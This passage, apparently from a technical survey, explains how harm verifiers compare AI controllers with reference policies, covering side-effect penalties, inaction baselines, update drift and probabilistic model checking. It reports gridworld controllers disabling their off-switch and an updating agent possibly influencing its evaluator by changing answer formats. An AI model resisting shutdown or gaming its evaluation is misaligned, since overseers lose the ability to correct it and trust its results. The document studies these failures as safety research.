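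The remedy is to continue both runs under the inaction policy, which is called an inaction rollout. For the action just taken, the verifier compares S(t + k, t) with S(t + k, t − 1) for k = 0, 1, 2, .... Two steps ahead, the vase is broken in the first run and intact in the second, so the verifier attributes the damage to the action that caused it. Turner and colleagues make the comparison at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues average it over all later steps, weighting the state k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1.

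An example from Turner and colleagues shows how much a comparison without rollouts can miss. A controller will shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. Suppose being on is worth 1 at the first step and, at each later step, 0.996 times what it was worth at the step before. Disabling the switch immediately is then worth 250 in total, and doing nothing for one step before disabling it is worth 249. A comparison without rollouts therefore gives a difference of only 1, while a comparison with shutting down gives 250.

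### What the experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines in gridworlds, which are very small simulated worlds made of squares. They combined each baseline with three measures of departure:

- unreachability: how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state;
- relative reachability: how much harder it has become, on average, to reach each possible state, compared with reaching it from the baseline state;
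- attainable utility: how much the controller's ability to collect various other rewards has changed.

The sushi and vase examples were two of the gridworlds. In the third, a box blocked the way to the goal. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it could never be moved again, and a slightly longer route left it movable. The controllers trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. This table lists the measures that led to the desired behaviour.

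| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability only | All three | Relative reachability, attainable utility |
| Inaction | All three | Unreachability and relative reachability, in some versions only | Relative reachability, attainable utility |
| Stepwise inaction | All three | All three | Relative reachability, attainable utility |

With the starting-state baseline, unreachability passed the sushi test only because the starting state was out of reach whatever the controller did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no influence. It failed the box test because pushing the box in either direction also made the baseline state unreachable, so the penalty was again the same for every choice. The exceptions in the vase test were versions that ignored reversible changes. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so they didn't penalize it and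 there was no penalty to offset.

A controller with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so the penalties caused the interference and the offsetting. This is good evidence that a badly chosen baseline can make a controller worse, but it doesn't show how often that would happen elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues designed the two worlds to bring out these failures. They also gave the controller a perfect model of what doing nothing would lead to, and chose the β that scored best on each test.

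Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds, changing one design choice at a time. Their full method, with stepwise inaction and rollouts, behaved as desired in all five. With the starting-state baseline, the controller blocked a pallet on its way to a person and disabled its off-switch. With the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. A version without rollouts also disabled its off-switch.

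Interference also appeared in a larger test. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) trained controllers with a starting-state penalty in worlds of 26 by 26 squares, where patterns grow and die by simple rules and some squares produce new patterns at random. In worlds with random growth, the controllers tended to destroy the squares that produced new patterns, because new growth counted as a change.

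Wainwright and Eckersley measured side effects after training, using inaction from the beginning of the run as the baseline. Inaction doesn't lead to a single state in a random world, so they compared 1,000 states from a run with the controller to 1,000 states from a run without it. This shows how the controller changes the world on average, but not what would have happened on a particular run without it.

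Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, later argued against the stepwise baseline. In their example, a controller has to open a door to leave a house for the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the controller receives a penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, doing nothing means leaving it open, so the baseline now includes the broken vase. The controller therefore has no reason to close the door and walks straight to the shop.

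They therefore recommend comparing against inaction from the beginning. The vase stays intact in that comparison, so the controller benefits from closing the door. This brings back the risk of offsetting, but they point out that closing the door is a useful kind of offsetting. To discourage the harmful kind, they suggest rewarding the controller for as long as the vase is safe, so that it gains nothing by rescuing the vase and then breaking it.

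Their experiments tested a reward for keeping future tasks possible, with and without comparison to an inaction policy. Adding the inaction policy reduced the controller's interference with the sushi from every episode to none. For a faster method that estimates the reward with a neural network, it reduced the average from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05.

Researchers have not settled on one baseline since then. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, partly because it guarantees that doing nothing carries no penalty. But in Wainwright and Eckersley's experiments, controllers with large penalties tended to do nothing and never finished their tasks. *RLVP* (2026) reports that training on a penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, reduced task success to zero on every random seed. Similarly, a controller that copies the inaction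 policy always passes a harm check, so anyone who wants a useful controller has to require separately that it does its job.

### When doing nothing is a disaster

All these comparisons assume that the inaction policy is a sensible standard, which it may not be for a moving car. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road that crashes whenever its controller does nothing. If the controller jerks the wheel and spills a passenger's coffee, it receives no penalty for the spill. Rollouts don't help, because they compare one step of steering with one step of doing nothing, then continue both runs with nobody steering. Both runs end in a crash with the coffee spilled.

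Even worse, as Wainwright and Eckersley point out, a controller that treats inaction at the last step as harmless may conclude that giving up control is the least disruptive choice.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better inaction policy for the car, such as following the road, but note that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. A policy that follows the road is already a driving controller, and somebody would have to check that it drives well. Their 2020 paper leaves the choice of policy open, but says that the policy should represent what happens by default and need not be safe, since the controller doesn't cause the bad outcomes of doing nothing.

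A harm verifier has the same flaw. If the inaction policy always causes at least M units of harm, the verifier passes every controller that never causes more than M.

Suppose the cart's aisle slopes down to a packing table. If the brake stays off, the cart always hits the packer, an injury scored as 10, while the driver of the vehicle behind is unhurt. We compare three controllers, first with this inaction policy and then with a policy that brakes gently and hurts nobody.

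| Controller | Packer's cost | Driver's cost | Harm against no braking, costs added together | Harm against no braking, person by person | Harm against gentle braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes gently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brakes sharply | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Brakes late and sharply | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

When the verifier adds everyone's costs together, it finds that all three controllers do zero harm compared with not braking, although the third injures two people on every run. If it instead calculates harm for each person separately, it counts the driver's injury, because the driver would have been safe if the cart had not braked. It still doesn't count the packer's injury, because the packer would have been hurt more badly without braking.

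A patient who can't breathe unaided dies if the ventilator's output is zero. Compared with that outcome, any ventilator that keeps the patient alive does no harm, even if it damages the lungs. Counting harm person by person doesn't change this. To detect the damage, the verifier needs a reference that also keeps the patient alive, such as a nurse squeezing a ventilation bag by hand.

Running the verifier on a known bad controller, such as the cart that brakes late and sharply, can reveal this flaw. If the controller passes, the inaction policy is too harmful to serve as the reference.

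## How does the choice of reference change the verdict?

The warehouse cart's controller brakes whenever the alarm sounds, at an expected cost of 0.114 per run. The comparison below sets this controller against three references, treating each person's cost separately.

| Reference | Reference's expected cost | Chance that the controller leaves someone worse off | Chance that it leaves someone better off | Change in expected cost |
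|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always brake | 0.6 | 0 | 0.162 | −0.486 |
| Coast | 1.0 | 0.038 | 0.1 | −0.886 |
| Ideal driver | 0.06 | 0.018 | 0 | +0.054 |

The cart and the warehouse are the same in all three comparisons. Compared with always braking, the controller is no worse for anyone in any circumstances. It still brakes for everyone who steps out, and it avoids harming the driver behind when there is no alarm. Compared with coasting, it is better on average but hurts the driver behind whenever it brakes with a vehicle close by. Compared with the ideal driver, it is never better, and false alarms make it 0.054 worse on average.

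A stricter reference doesn't always make the controller look more harmful. Counted person by person, the controller's expected harm is 0.114 against coasting but only 0.054 against the ideal driver, a much stricter reference. Like the controller, the ideal driver brakes for pedestrians when a vehicle is close behind, so the driver of that vehicle gets hurt in both runs and the injury isn't counted as harm. Readers therefore can't judge from the harm figure alone how strict the reference was.

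### What people owe each other

Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) say in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* that a reference is necessary because harm is "inherently relative", so a verifier has to choose one. Richens and colleagues compare the reference to the control group in a drug trial, which researchers have to choose before they can measure an effect. They give no general method for choosing a reference, but their examples show which ones people usually have in mind.

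In one example, Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Bob would have been happier with the clubs, so Alice harmed him if the reference is giving them to him. Most people would say she merely failed to benefit him. This is the omission problem, one of the two that Bradley considered very serious. Richens and colleagues solve it by making "not giving" the reference, which reduces the harm to zero.

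Now suppose Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and withholds clubs that Bob has already paid for. The causal model is the same, because Bob has the clubs exactly when Alice hands them over. His utility is also the same, 1 with the clubs and 0 without. The only difference is that Alice owes Bob the clubs, which makes handing them over the natural reference, so the harm is 1.

Richens and colleagues also describe two medical cases in which an untreated patient dies. In the first, a doctor fails to give the drug that clinical guidelines require. In the second, a bystander with no duty of care doesn't treat the patient. Suppose the drug is the one from the earlier example, which cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. For the doctor, the reference is giving the drug, which would have saved the patient with probability 0.6, so the expected harm is 0.6. For the bystander, the reference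 is giving no treatment, so the harm is zero, although they add that failing to help may still be wrong.

Duty doesn't always determine which reference to use. Judging the doctor's conduct requires a different reference from judging the drug's effects, as the earlier dispute over the allergic patient showed. If the patient died of an allergy to the second drug, the expected harm compared with no treatment is 0.5, because half of the allergic patients would have survived untreated.

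The same reasoning applies to the cart. Suppose a fault prevents it from braking and it hits a pedestrian. The harm is 0 compared with coasting, as it was for the bystander, and 10 compared with the ideal driver. If workers walk in the aisle because the warehouse has told them that the cart stops for people, the cart is in a position like the shop clerk's, and coasting is the wrong reference for judging the fault.

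Where no duty is obvious, existing practice often serves as the reference. Scauda and colleagues measure harm relative to the treatment each patient gets now. In one of their examples, three treatments work for 15%, 65% and 20% of a group. If a hospital moves everyone to the second treatment, the switch can only harm people for whom the old treatment worked. It could therefore harm up to 15% of the patients on the first treatment, up to 20% of those on the third, and nobody already on the second. Choosing this reference also involves a judgement that people have a claim to what they already get.

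### Rules that avoid naming one reference

One alternative is a default utility, a fixed level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. Richens and colleagues object with another example about golf clubs. Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Alice, who owes Bob nothing, keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. For the robbery to count as harm, the default must be higher than Bob's utility after it. But Bob would have been better off if Alice had given him her clubs, so by the same default Alice also harmed him.

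Beckers and colleagues allow a modeller to set a lower default for Alice than for Eve, but the modeller would then have to decide what each of them owes Bob. Choosing a reference policy requires the same judgement.

A default can also be unattainable. If the default is good health and surgery can relieve a disease only temporarily, even a successful operation leaves the patient below the default. Beckers and colleagues also require that some alternative would have led to a better outcome, so they don't count the operation as harmful.

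Another rule compares the controller with whichever action would have turned out best in each circumstance. If the verifier adds everyone's costs together, this is the same as comparing the controller with the ideal driver, who brakes for a person and otherwise coasts. If the verifier counts each person separately, no controller can have zero expected harm. When a person is in front and a vehicle is close behind, braking is best for the pedestrian and coasting is best for the driver, so either action harms someone. Even the ideal driver then has an expected harm of 0.06.

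As with the two drugs, this rule penalizes a controller for lacking information it couldn't have had. A natural fix is to compare the controller with the best rule that uses the same information. When the cart's alarm sounds, the average harm is 0.6 from braking and about 5.3 from coasting. When it doesn't sound, nobody is in front and coasting does no harm. The controller is therefore already the best rule for this alarm, and its shortfall is zero.

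But this repair excuses the maker for fitting a poor alarm. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute over a hospital system that reads brain scans. The system is more accurate than people overall, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably have lived if a person had read the scan. The hospital might nevertheless argue that using the system is the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy should count. Their disagreement is about the reference, so better data on the system's accuracy wouldn't settle it.

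A third rule is to list several references and require the controller to do no worse than any of them. Britain's 2024 Act on automated vehicles, with its two comparisons, has a list of this kind. The difficulty is that the references can conflict. Suppose the list for the cart contains coasting and always braking:

- If nobody may be worse off, no controller can pass, because of the case with a person in front and a vehicle behind.
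- If total cost may not be higher in any circumstances, only a controller that matches the ideal driver's costs can pass.
- If only expected cost counts, the controller needs at most 0.6 and passes easily with 0.114.

When the comparison uses expected total cost, however, a list of references adds nothing, because a controller that does as well as the best reference does at least as well as the others. A list is more useful when each reference sets the standard for something different. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes such a rule for AI agents that change their own prompts, tools or workflows. An update must beat the current version on at least one main objective and stay within a small margin of a fixed earlier version on every protected capability.

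### From worse to catastrophic

Marklund and colleagues point out that comparing a controller with the best possible behaviour doesn't distinguish a harmful controller from a merely imperfect one. Comparing it with a single lower reference shows whether it does better or worse than that reference, but not how serious the difference is. For example, a robot that knocks over a vase leaves people worse off than they would have been without it, but this isn't a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues therefore use two reference values.

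Marklund and colleagues' baseline value, V∅, is the expected value to people if the world continues from its present state and nobody deploys the agent. An inaction value is the value to people if the agent is deployed but always chooses to do nothing. Marklund and colleagues call the two values similar, but in the earlier grid example they were about 7.8 and 4.1. Research on side effects uses inaction to discourage an agent from changing things, whereas Marklund and colleagues use the baseline to judge how well people fare.

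Their other reference is the orthogonal value, V⊥, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Formally, this course of events is independent of people's preferences and has the shortest possible description as a computer program. They illustrate it with the building game Minecraft. Arranging the game's blocks at random would destroy a city that a player had spent years building, but the result would still be better than a city designed by someone who wanted the player to hate it.

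A level of performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × V⊥ + (1 − η) × V∅

At η = 0, "η-catastrophic" means only that people do no better than they would without the agent. At η = 1, it means they have lost everything that separates the baseline from an arbitrary world. In the grid example, V⊥ is 0, so the agent that always stays put is η-catastrophic for every η up to about 0.47. An agent that takes control and then does nothing is therefore almost halfway to η = 1 on this measure, although it would count as harmless if measured against inaction.

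The scale makes sense only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value, which Marklund and colleagues expect in realistic cases.

### References that are too easy to beat

A harmful reference can make a poor controller look harmless, as the sloping aisle showed. A reference that always brakes can have the same effect. Suppose a cart brakes for every person who steps out and also on half of all other runs. Its expected cost is 0.33, nearly three times the original controller's, but nobody is ever worse off than with a cart that always brakes. Printing the reference's own expected cost beside the verdict, as in the table of three references, at least lets readers see how harmful the reference is.

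The problem is worse when the party under assessment controls the reference. In an example that Beckers and colleagues discuss, the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. He would otherwise have sprayed both, though he could also have left Batman alone. Compared with what he would otherwise have done, the Joker benefited Batman, so his own plans can't be used as the reference. Beckers and colleagues find harm because they consider every alternative, including leaving Batman alone. Someone using the definition of Richens and colleagues could get the same result by making that alternative the reference.

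A manufacturer can gain the same advantage by limiting the options, as when Bob's car could only do nothing or steer into the fence. It can also change the reference repeatedly. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, report that companies have used product changes to hold off competitors, who find it hard to compare their products with a benchmark that keeps changing.

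An AI agent that updates itself might influence the comparison too, for example by changing the format of the answers that an evaluator sees. Lonkar's procedure therefore fixes the references, measures and margins before anyone sees the results, and tests each update on fresh cases. Marklund and colleagues similarly calculate their reference values from the beliefs of the designer or a third party, because the agent's own beliefs are part of what they want to judge. These precautions prevent anyone from changing the reference after seeing the results, but not from picking an easy one at the start, so somebody independent has to make or approve that choice.

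### A chain of versions

Software makers often accept a new version unless it is worse than the previous one by more than a small margin. The margin allows useful updates that leave some measures unchanged or slightly lower, but these losses can add up over many updates.

Suppose the cart's margin is 0.02 in expected cost, and each update makes the cart fail to brake for another 2% of the people who step out. Each update then adds 0.0188 to the expected cost.

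| Updates | People the cart fails to brake for | Expected cost | Increase over previous version | Increase over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.114 | – | – |
| 1 | 2% | 0.133 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.152 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.302 | 0.019 | 0.188 |
| 48 | 96% | 1.016 | 0.019 | 0.902 |

Every version passes, but the 48th update makes the cart worse than one with no brake. If the verifier instead compares every version with the original, the second update fails, and the harm from any accepted version can't exceed 0.134.

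Researchers who test drugs call this drift bio-creep. Feng and colleagues study it for medical software that learns from new data. They accept an update if it is within the margin on every measure and better on at least one. Requiring an improvement doesn't prevent drift, because an update can gain slightly on one measure and lose much more on another. They mention a program that detects blocked blood vessels in brain scans, with 87% sensitivity (the share of blockages it finds) and 89% specificity (the share of healthy scans it clears). Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points, and each update raises one measure by 0.1 points and lowers the other by 2, alternating which one improves. After ten such updates, all acceptable under the rule, sensitivity is 77.5% and specificity is 79.5%.

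Drift can occur even without a margin if the test only counts how many people gain and lose, as in Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example. A direct comparison with no treatment would have ruled out the final switch to weak antibiotics. They also consider giving harm more weight than benefit. At most two thirds of patients gain from either switch, so a doctor who weights harm more than twice as heavily as benefit would reject both.

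A fixed reference has a drawback too, because it lets later versions undo earlier improvements. If one version of the cart reduces the expected cost to 0.07, the next can raise it back to 0.134 and still pass. Lonkar's requirement to beat the current version on some main objective makes this less likely, but a protected measure can still get worse.

Tests can also pass bad updates by mistake. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a bad update, and a company submits 20 bad updates with independent test results, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, bio-creep was common under simple policies that ignored this accumulation of errors. Policies that limited errors over the whole sequence kept bio-creep under control and approved beneficial updates almost as readily as the simple policies did.

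The fixed reference may eventually become obsolete, for instance because it needs sensors that nobody makes any more. Lonkar then requires a bridge test, which compares the new reference directly with the old one, and derives a limit on the total loss across all replacements. Suppose each new reference for the cart may be 0.01 worse than the last, and each version may be 0.02 worse than the current reference. After three replacements, the expected cost can be at most 0.114 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.164. Some drift is possible again, but only when somebody replaces the reference, and anyone can calculate its limit in advance.

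## How does a model checker compare the average harm of two policies?

A limit on drift in expected cost is useful only if verifiers can calculate that cost. A table of eight circumstances is enough for a single run of the cart. For systems that act over many steps, verifiers use a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates probabilities and averages over all the runs of a model.

### When every uncertainty has a probability

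If the controller is fixed and the environment has no open choices, the model is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The expected cost from each state then satisfies a linear equation. Suppose the cart makes run after run, and after each run the shift ends with probability 0.1. Let x be the controller's expected cost for the rest of the shift. The next run costs 0.114 on average, and with probability 0.9 there is another run after it, so

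x = 0.114 + 0.9x, which gives x = 1.14.

For coasting, the equation is y = 1.0 + 0.9y, which gives y = 10. The controller therefore saves 8.86 per shift.

Probabilities of events work the same way. The controller hurts somebody only when it brakes with a vehicle close behind, which happens on 3.8% of runs. If p is the probability that it hurts anybody before the shift ends, then

p = 0.038 + 0.962 × 0.9 × p,

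so p is about 0.28. For coasting, the same calculation gives about 0.53.

The model checker solves each system's equations separately and subtracts the results. It needs no product of the two systems, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, however their runs are paired. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a wide class of comparisons between probabilities. Once the schedulers are fixed, a model checker can calculate every probability in the comparison on the original model. It still needs a product to check that two runs always visit a certain state at the same moment, or to calculate the probability that the same person is worse off, because both depend on which runs are paired.

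As with a single run, the saving of 8.86 is a net figure, so it doesn't show how much harm and how much benefit went into it.

### When nobody knows how often vehicles follow

Let f be the probability that a vehicle follows closely, which has been 0.2 so far. Suppose we know only that f is between 0.1 and 0.9. The model then becomes an MDP in which a scheduler chooses between light traffic, with f = 0.1, and heavy traffic, with f = 0.9. The scheduler can produce any value in between by choosing randomly between the two.

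The controller brakes on 19% of runs, so its expected cost is 0.19 × 3 × f = 0.57f.

| Policy | Expected cost | Lowest and highest | Probability that somebody is hurt | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 0.57f | 0.057 and 0.513 | 0.19f | 0.019 and 0.171 |
| Coast | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always brake | 3f | 0.3 and 2.7 | f | 0.1 and 0.9 |

The controller has a lower expected cost than coasting for every value of f, but it is more likely to injure someone once f exceeds 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. In heavy traffic it injures someone on 17% of runs, compared with 10% for coasting. Both results are correct because the controller prevents severe injuries to pedestrians but causes milder injuries to drivers. A specification that requires only "less harm on average" doesn't settle which measure to use.

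A model checker can easily find the lowest and highest harm of each policy, but comparing these values can mislead in either direction.

If the reference policy is to always brake, the controller does less harm on average at every f, by 3f − 0.57f = 2.43f, which is at least 0.243. But the controller's highest average harm, 0.513, is above the reference's lowest, 0.3. A check that compares these two numbers rejects the controller, but only because it compares the controller in heavy traffic with the reference in light traffic.

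Comparing two policies by their worst cases can make a bad change look like an improvement. Suppose somebody proposes removing the brake and compares the probability of an injury with that under the present controller. The highest probability is 0.1 for coasting and 0.171 for the present controller, so removing the brake looks safer. At f = 0.2, however, the probability is 0.1 for coasting and only 0.038 for the present controller.

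Comparing the controller's worst case with the reference's best case makes sense if the two systems face different conditions. For example, if the reference is a cart in another warehouse with its own traffic, a guarantee has to cover heavy traffic in one building and light traffic in the other.

### One environment for both runs

When both policies are supposed to face the same conditions, the verifier can build a product MDP. Like the earlier product without probabilities, it runs the policies side by side and tracks the controller's cost minus the reference's. Whenever the environment has a choice, the scheduler now makes it once for both policies. The model checker looks for the scheduler that maximizes the expected difference in cost, rather than for a single bad state.

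If this maximum is zero or less, the controller's expected cost is no higher than the reference's in any of these environments. When the reference policy is to always brake, the difference is 0.057 − 0.3 = −0.243 in light traffic and 0.513 − 2.7 = −2.187 in heavy traffic. The maximum is −0.243, which is below zero, so the controller passes. Ordinary probabilistic model checkers can do this calculation because maximising an expected total on an MDP is one of their standard tasks.

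The product has a weakness, which is that its scheduler sees both runs. Suppose we compare the cart's controller with itself, and the product gives each copy its own sensor noise. Both copies meet the same pedestrians. The scheduler chooses the traffic after it has seen which alarms went off. If only the first copy is about to brake for nothing, the scheduler picks heavy traffic, and if only the second is, it picks light traffic. Each of these cases has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081. In all other cases the copies behave alike and the difference is zero. The expected difference is

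0.081 × 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.194,

so the controller appears to be worse than itself. No real traffic could produce this result, because it would have to react to an alarm on a cart in a world that doesn't exist.

A proof with the product is still sound. The scheduler that sees both runs can do everything that an environment without this knowledge can do, so if it can't make the controller look worse, no shared environment can. But a failed check may be a false alarm. The verifier can often make the check less pessimistic by changing the model. The false difference disappears if both copies share the same noise, or if the scheduler has to choose the traffic before the noise occurs. Choosing the traffic first is more realistic if f describes how busy the warehouse is that day.

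Drivers who react to the cart are harder to handle. If a driver drops back when the cart brakes, the two sides can't share every choice, because the driver sees different things in the two runs. Once the choices are separate, the scheduler can pick the worst reaction for the controller and the best for the reference, which makes the check more pessimistic again. As with the pedestrian at the kerb, the remedy is to have the scheduler choose the driver's plan at the start and apply it on both sides.

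### Two logics for comparing probabilities

HyperLTL, the language for relations between runs, cannot express probabilities. Two groups independently proposed languages for MDPs that can, and presented them at the same conference in 2020. Like HyperLTL's designers, both groups were thinking mainly of computer security.

Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, extended a logic called HyperPCTL, which two of them had designed for Markov chains. A formula first quantifies over schedulers and then over starting states, and it can compare, add and multiply the resulting probabilities. If the model has one starting state for the controller and another for the reference, a claim about injuries might read

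∀σ ∀s ∀s′. ( ctrl(s) ∧ ref(s′) ) → P(injury from s) ≤ P(injury from s′)

where σ is a scheduler that both runs use.

*Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) introduced Probabilistic Hyper Logic (PHL), which quantifies over schedulers and over the individual runs that each scheduler makes possible. One example, which is close to a question about harm, involves a car on a highway that may enter the opposite lane while another car is approaching. The formula compares two schedulers, which here represent ways of driving. One never enters the lane in that situation, and the other differs only by sometimes doing so. The formula is true if there is such a pair for which entering the lane makes an accident more likely. Another example, with two robots in a warehouse, requires that the second robot's plan hardly affect the first one's chance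 of reaching its goal.

PHL can also state that two environments make the same choices:

∀σ ∀σ′. ( ∀π:σ ∀π′:σ′. ctrl(π) ∧ ref(π′) ∧ G( choice(π) = choice(π′) ) ) → P(injury under σ) ≤ P(injury under σ′)

Here π is any run under σ, π′ is any run under σ′, and "choice" is what the environment decides at each step. The condition applies to every pair of runs, including pairs with different chance events, so the environment's choices can't depend on any chance event in either run and their sequence must be fixed in advance. This is a good description of traffic that nobody adjusts, but not of a driver who reacts.

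### Does one scheduler make the same choices twice?

The HyperPCTL formula above uses one scheduler for both runs, but the controller and the reference may still face different traffic. Ábrahám and colleagues define a scheduler as a machine with internal modes, and its starting mode may depend on the starting state. The scheduler can therefore choose heavy traffic when the run starts with the controller and light traffic when it starts with the reference.

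The same is true in the work of Gerlach and colleagues on relational reachability, which checks how one probability of reaching a state relates to another. They define a scheduler as a function of the history so far, including the starting state. They prove that a single scheduler started from two different states can achieve whatever two independent schedulers could. A claim that begins "for every scheduler" therefore compares the controller's worst case with the reference's best case. The cart fails this comparison against always braking, by 0.513 − 0.3 = 0.213, although it is better at every shared f.

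A memoryless scheduler is more restricted because its choices depend only on the current state. In an example from Gerlach and colleagues, every deterministic memoryless scheduler gives the same probability of reaching the goal from either of two starting states, but a scheduler with memory can make the probabilities differ by recording where the run began. Requiring a memoryless scheduler would solve the cart's problem only if the two runs passed through the same states. Every state in the cart's model has to record which policy is in control, so the runs share no states, and even a memoryless scheduler can give them different traffic.

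Using the same letter for the scheduler on both sides does not guarantee shared choices, so a verifier who wants them has to build them into the model, as the product does, or state them as a condition, as in PHL.

Memory also matters when the cart makes many runs, because a scheduler with memory can change f between runs, while an unknown constant f stays the same. Gerlach and colleagues illustrate the difference with the mathematician John von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin. The coin is tossed twice. If the tosses differ, the first one is the result, and otherwise the procedure starts again. With a constant bias, heads followed by tails is as likely as tails followed by heads, so the result is fair. If the bias can vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from toss to toss, the probabilities of the two results can differ by about 0.04. Gerlach and colleagues use their algorithm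 to establish that these probabilities are not always equal but never differ by more than 0.05. The distinction doesn't affect the comparison between the cart's controller and always braking, because the controller is better at every f and therefore over any sequence of runs.

### Why no algorithm can decide every comparison

Each group proves that its logic is undecidable on MDPs, so no algorithm can determine the truth of every formula on every model. Dimitrova and colleagues also prove this for formulas of the form used above, in which two schedulers must make the same choices.

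The proofs start from a problem already known to be undecidable. A probabilistic Büchi automaton is a machine that reads an endless sequence of letters and moves to a random state after each one. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some sequence gives it a positive probability of visiting certain states infinitely often. This becomes a question about an MDP if the scheduler chooses the letters and a formula requires them to be the same on all runs. The scheduler's choices then cannot depend on which states the machine has visited. An algorithm that could decide the formula could also solve the original problem, so no such algorithm exists.

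An environment with full information is therefore easier to analyse than one whose choices are fixed in advance, which is why verifiers use the product even though its scheduler has more information than it should. However, the proof relies on infinite runs. If runs have a fixed length and the scheduler has finitely many choices at each step, a computer can in principle try every sequence of choices.

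Restricting the schedulers also makes the problem decidable. Ábrahám and colleagues allow only schedulers with no memory and no randomness, and a finite model has finitely many of these. For formulas with a single "for some" scheduler quantifier, the problem is then NP-complete, so solving it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Their prototype translates the model and the formula into one large set of logical and arithmetical constraints and passes it to a solver. It was slow even on tiny models. Checking whether an encryption program leaks its key through its running time took 43 minutes for a model with 112 states. Finding a way to imitate a die with a fair coin took more than 16 hours for a model with 20 states and 404 transitions.

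Dimitrova and colleagues allow schedulers with memory and approach the answer from two sides. To prove a claim, they build a product, remove whatever violates the condition on the choices, and calculate the maximum over schedulers that see all the runs. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the size of the formula. If the maximum is within the bound, the claim is true. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

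To refute a claim, they search for a counterexample among separate schedulers with limited memory. Such a counterexample is valid because neither scheduler's choices depend on the other's run. They implemented this search and tried it on robots heading for the same cell of a grid. With two robots and 625 states, the search took under three minutes to show that one robot's plan could change the other's chance of success by more than 0.25. With three robots and only 36 states, it took more than nine minutes. Nearly all of that time went into constructing candidate schedulers, including 460 seconds for the ninth and last candidate.

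### Relational reachability

Many useful comparisons don't need the full power of these logics. In the problem that Gerlach and colleagues solve, a claim compares a weighted sum of probabilities with a constant:

q₁ × P(reach T₁) + q₂ × P(reach T₂) + ... > q

Each T is a set of target states, and each probability may have its own starting state and its own scheduler. The weights q₁, q₂ and so on may be negative. The algorithm determines whether some choice of schedulers makes the inequality true. To prove that a claim holds for all schedulers, the verifier checks that no choice of schedulers makes the claim's negation true.

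The cart's expected cost has this form, because it equals 10 times the probability of hitting a pedestrian plus 3 times the probability of hurting a driver. To find out whether any shared environment makes the controller worse than the reference, the verifier takes the product and looks for a scheduler with

10 × P(pedestrian hit, controller) + 3 × P(driver hurt, controller) − 10 × P(pedestrian hit, reference) − 3 × P(driver hurt, reference) > 0.

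The algorithm has four steps.

1. **Group the probabilities.** Probabilities with the same starting state and the same scheduler belong together. Each group gets an independent scheduler, which is legitimate because a scheduler can remember where it started. In the cart's product all four probabilities start from the same state, so they form one group and the environment's choices stay shared.
2. **Unfold the goals.** The algorithm extends every state of the MDP with a record of the targets that the run has already reached. The first visit to a target earns a reward equal to its weight, and later visits earn nothing. For the cart, the first injury to a driver on the controller's side earns 3, and the first on the reference's side earns −3.
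3. **Optimise.** For each group, the algorithm finds the highest expected reward, and also the lowest if the claim is about equality. It can do this exactly with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints.
4. **Add up.** The algorithm adds the results for all groups and compares the total with the constant q.

Neither the cart's controller nor the always-braking reference hits a pedestrian, so only the drivers contribute to the reward. The highest expected reward under any scheduler is 3 × 0.019 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.243, in light traffic. This is below zero, so the controller passes. If the verifier instead starts the controller and the reference from separate states, the first step puts them into two groups. The algorithm then adds the highest reward for the controller's group, 0.513, to the highest for the reference's group, −0.3. The total is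 0.213, which is above zero, so the controller fails. The two models differ only in whether the controller and the reference share the environment's choices.

To check a claim that two probabilities are equal, the algorithm only has to check whether the constant lies in the range from the lowest to the highest total that a scheduler can give. Every value in this range is achievable, because if one scheduler gives a total below the constant and another gives a total above it, a scheduler that picks one of them at random at the start, with suitable odds, gives exactly the constant.

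The method counts each target only once, so it underestimates the harm if the cart can hurt several drivers during a shift. The verifier then has to use separate targets for successive injuries, or assign harm values directly to the steps of the product and maximise the expected total.

### What makes a comparison hard

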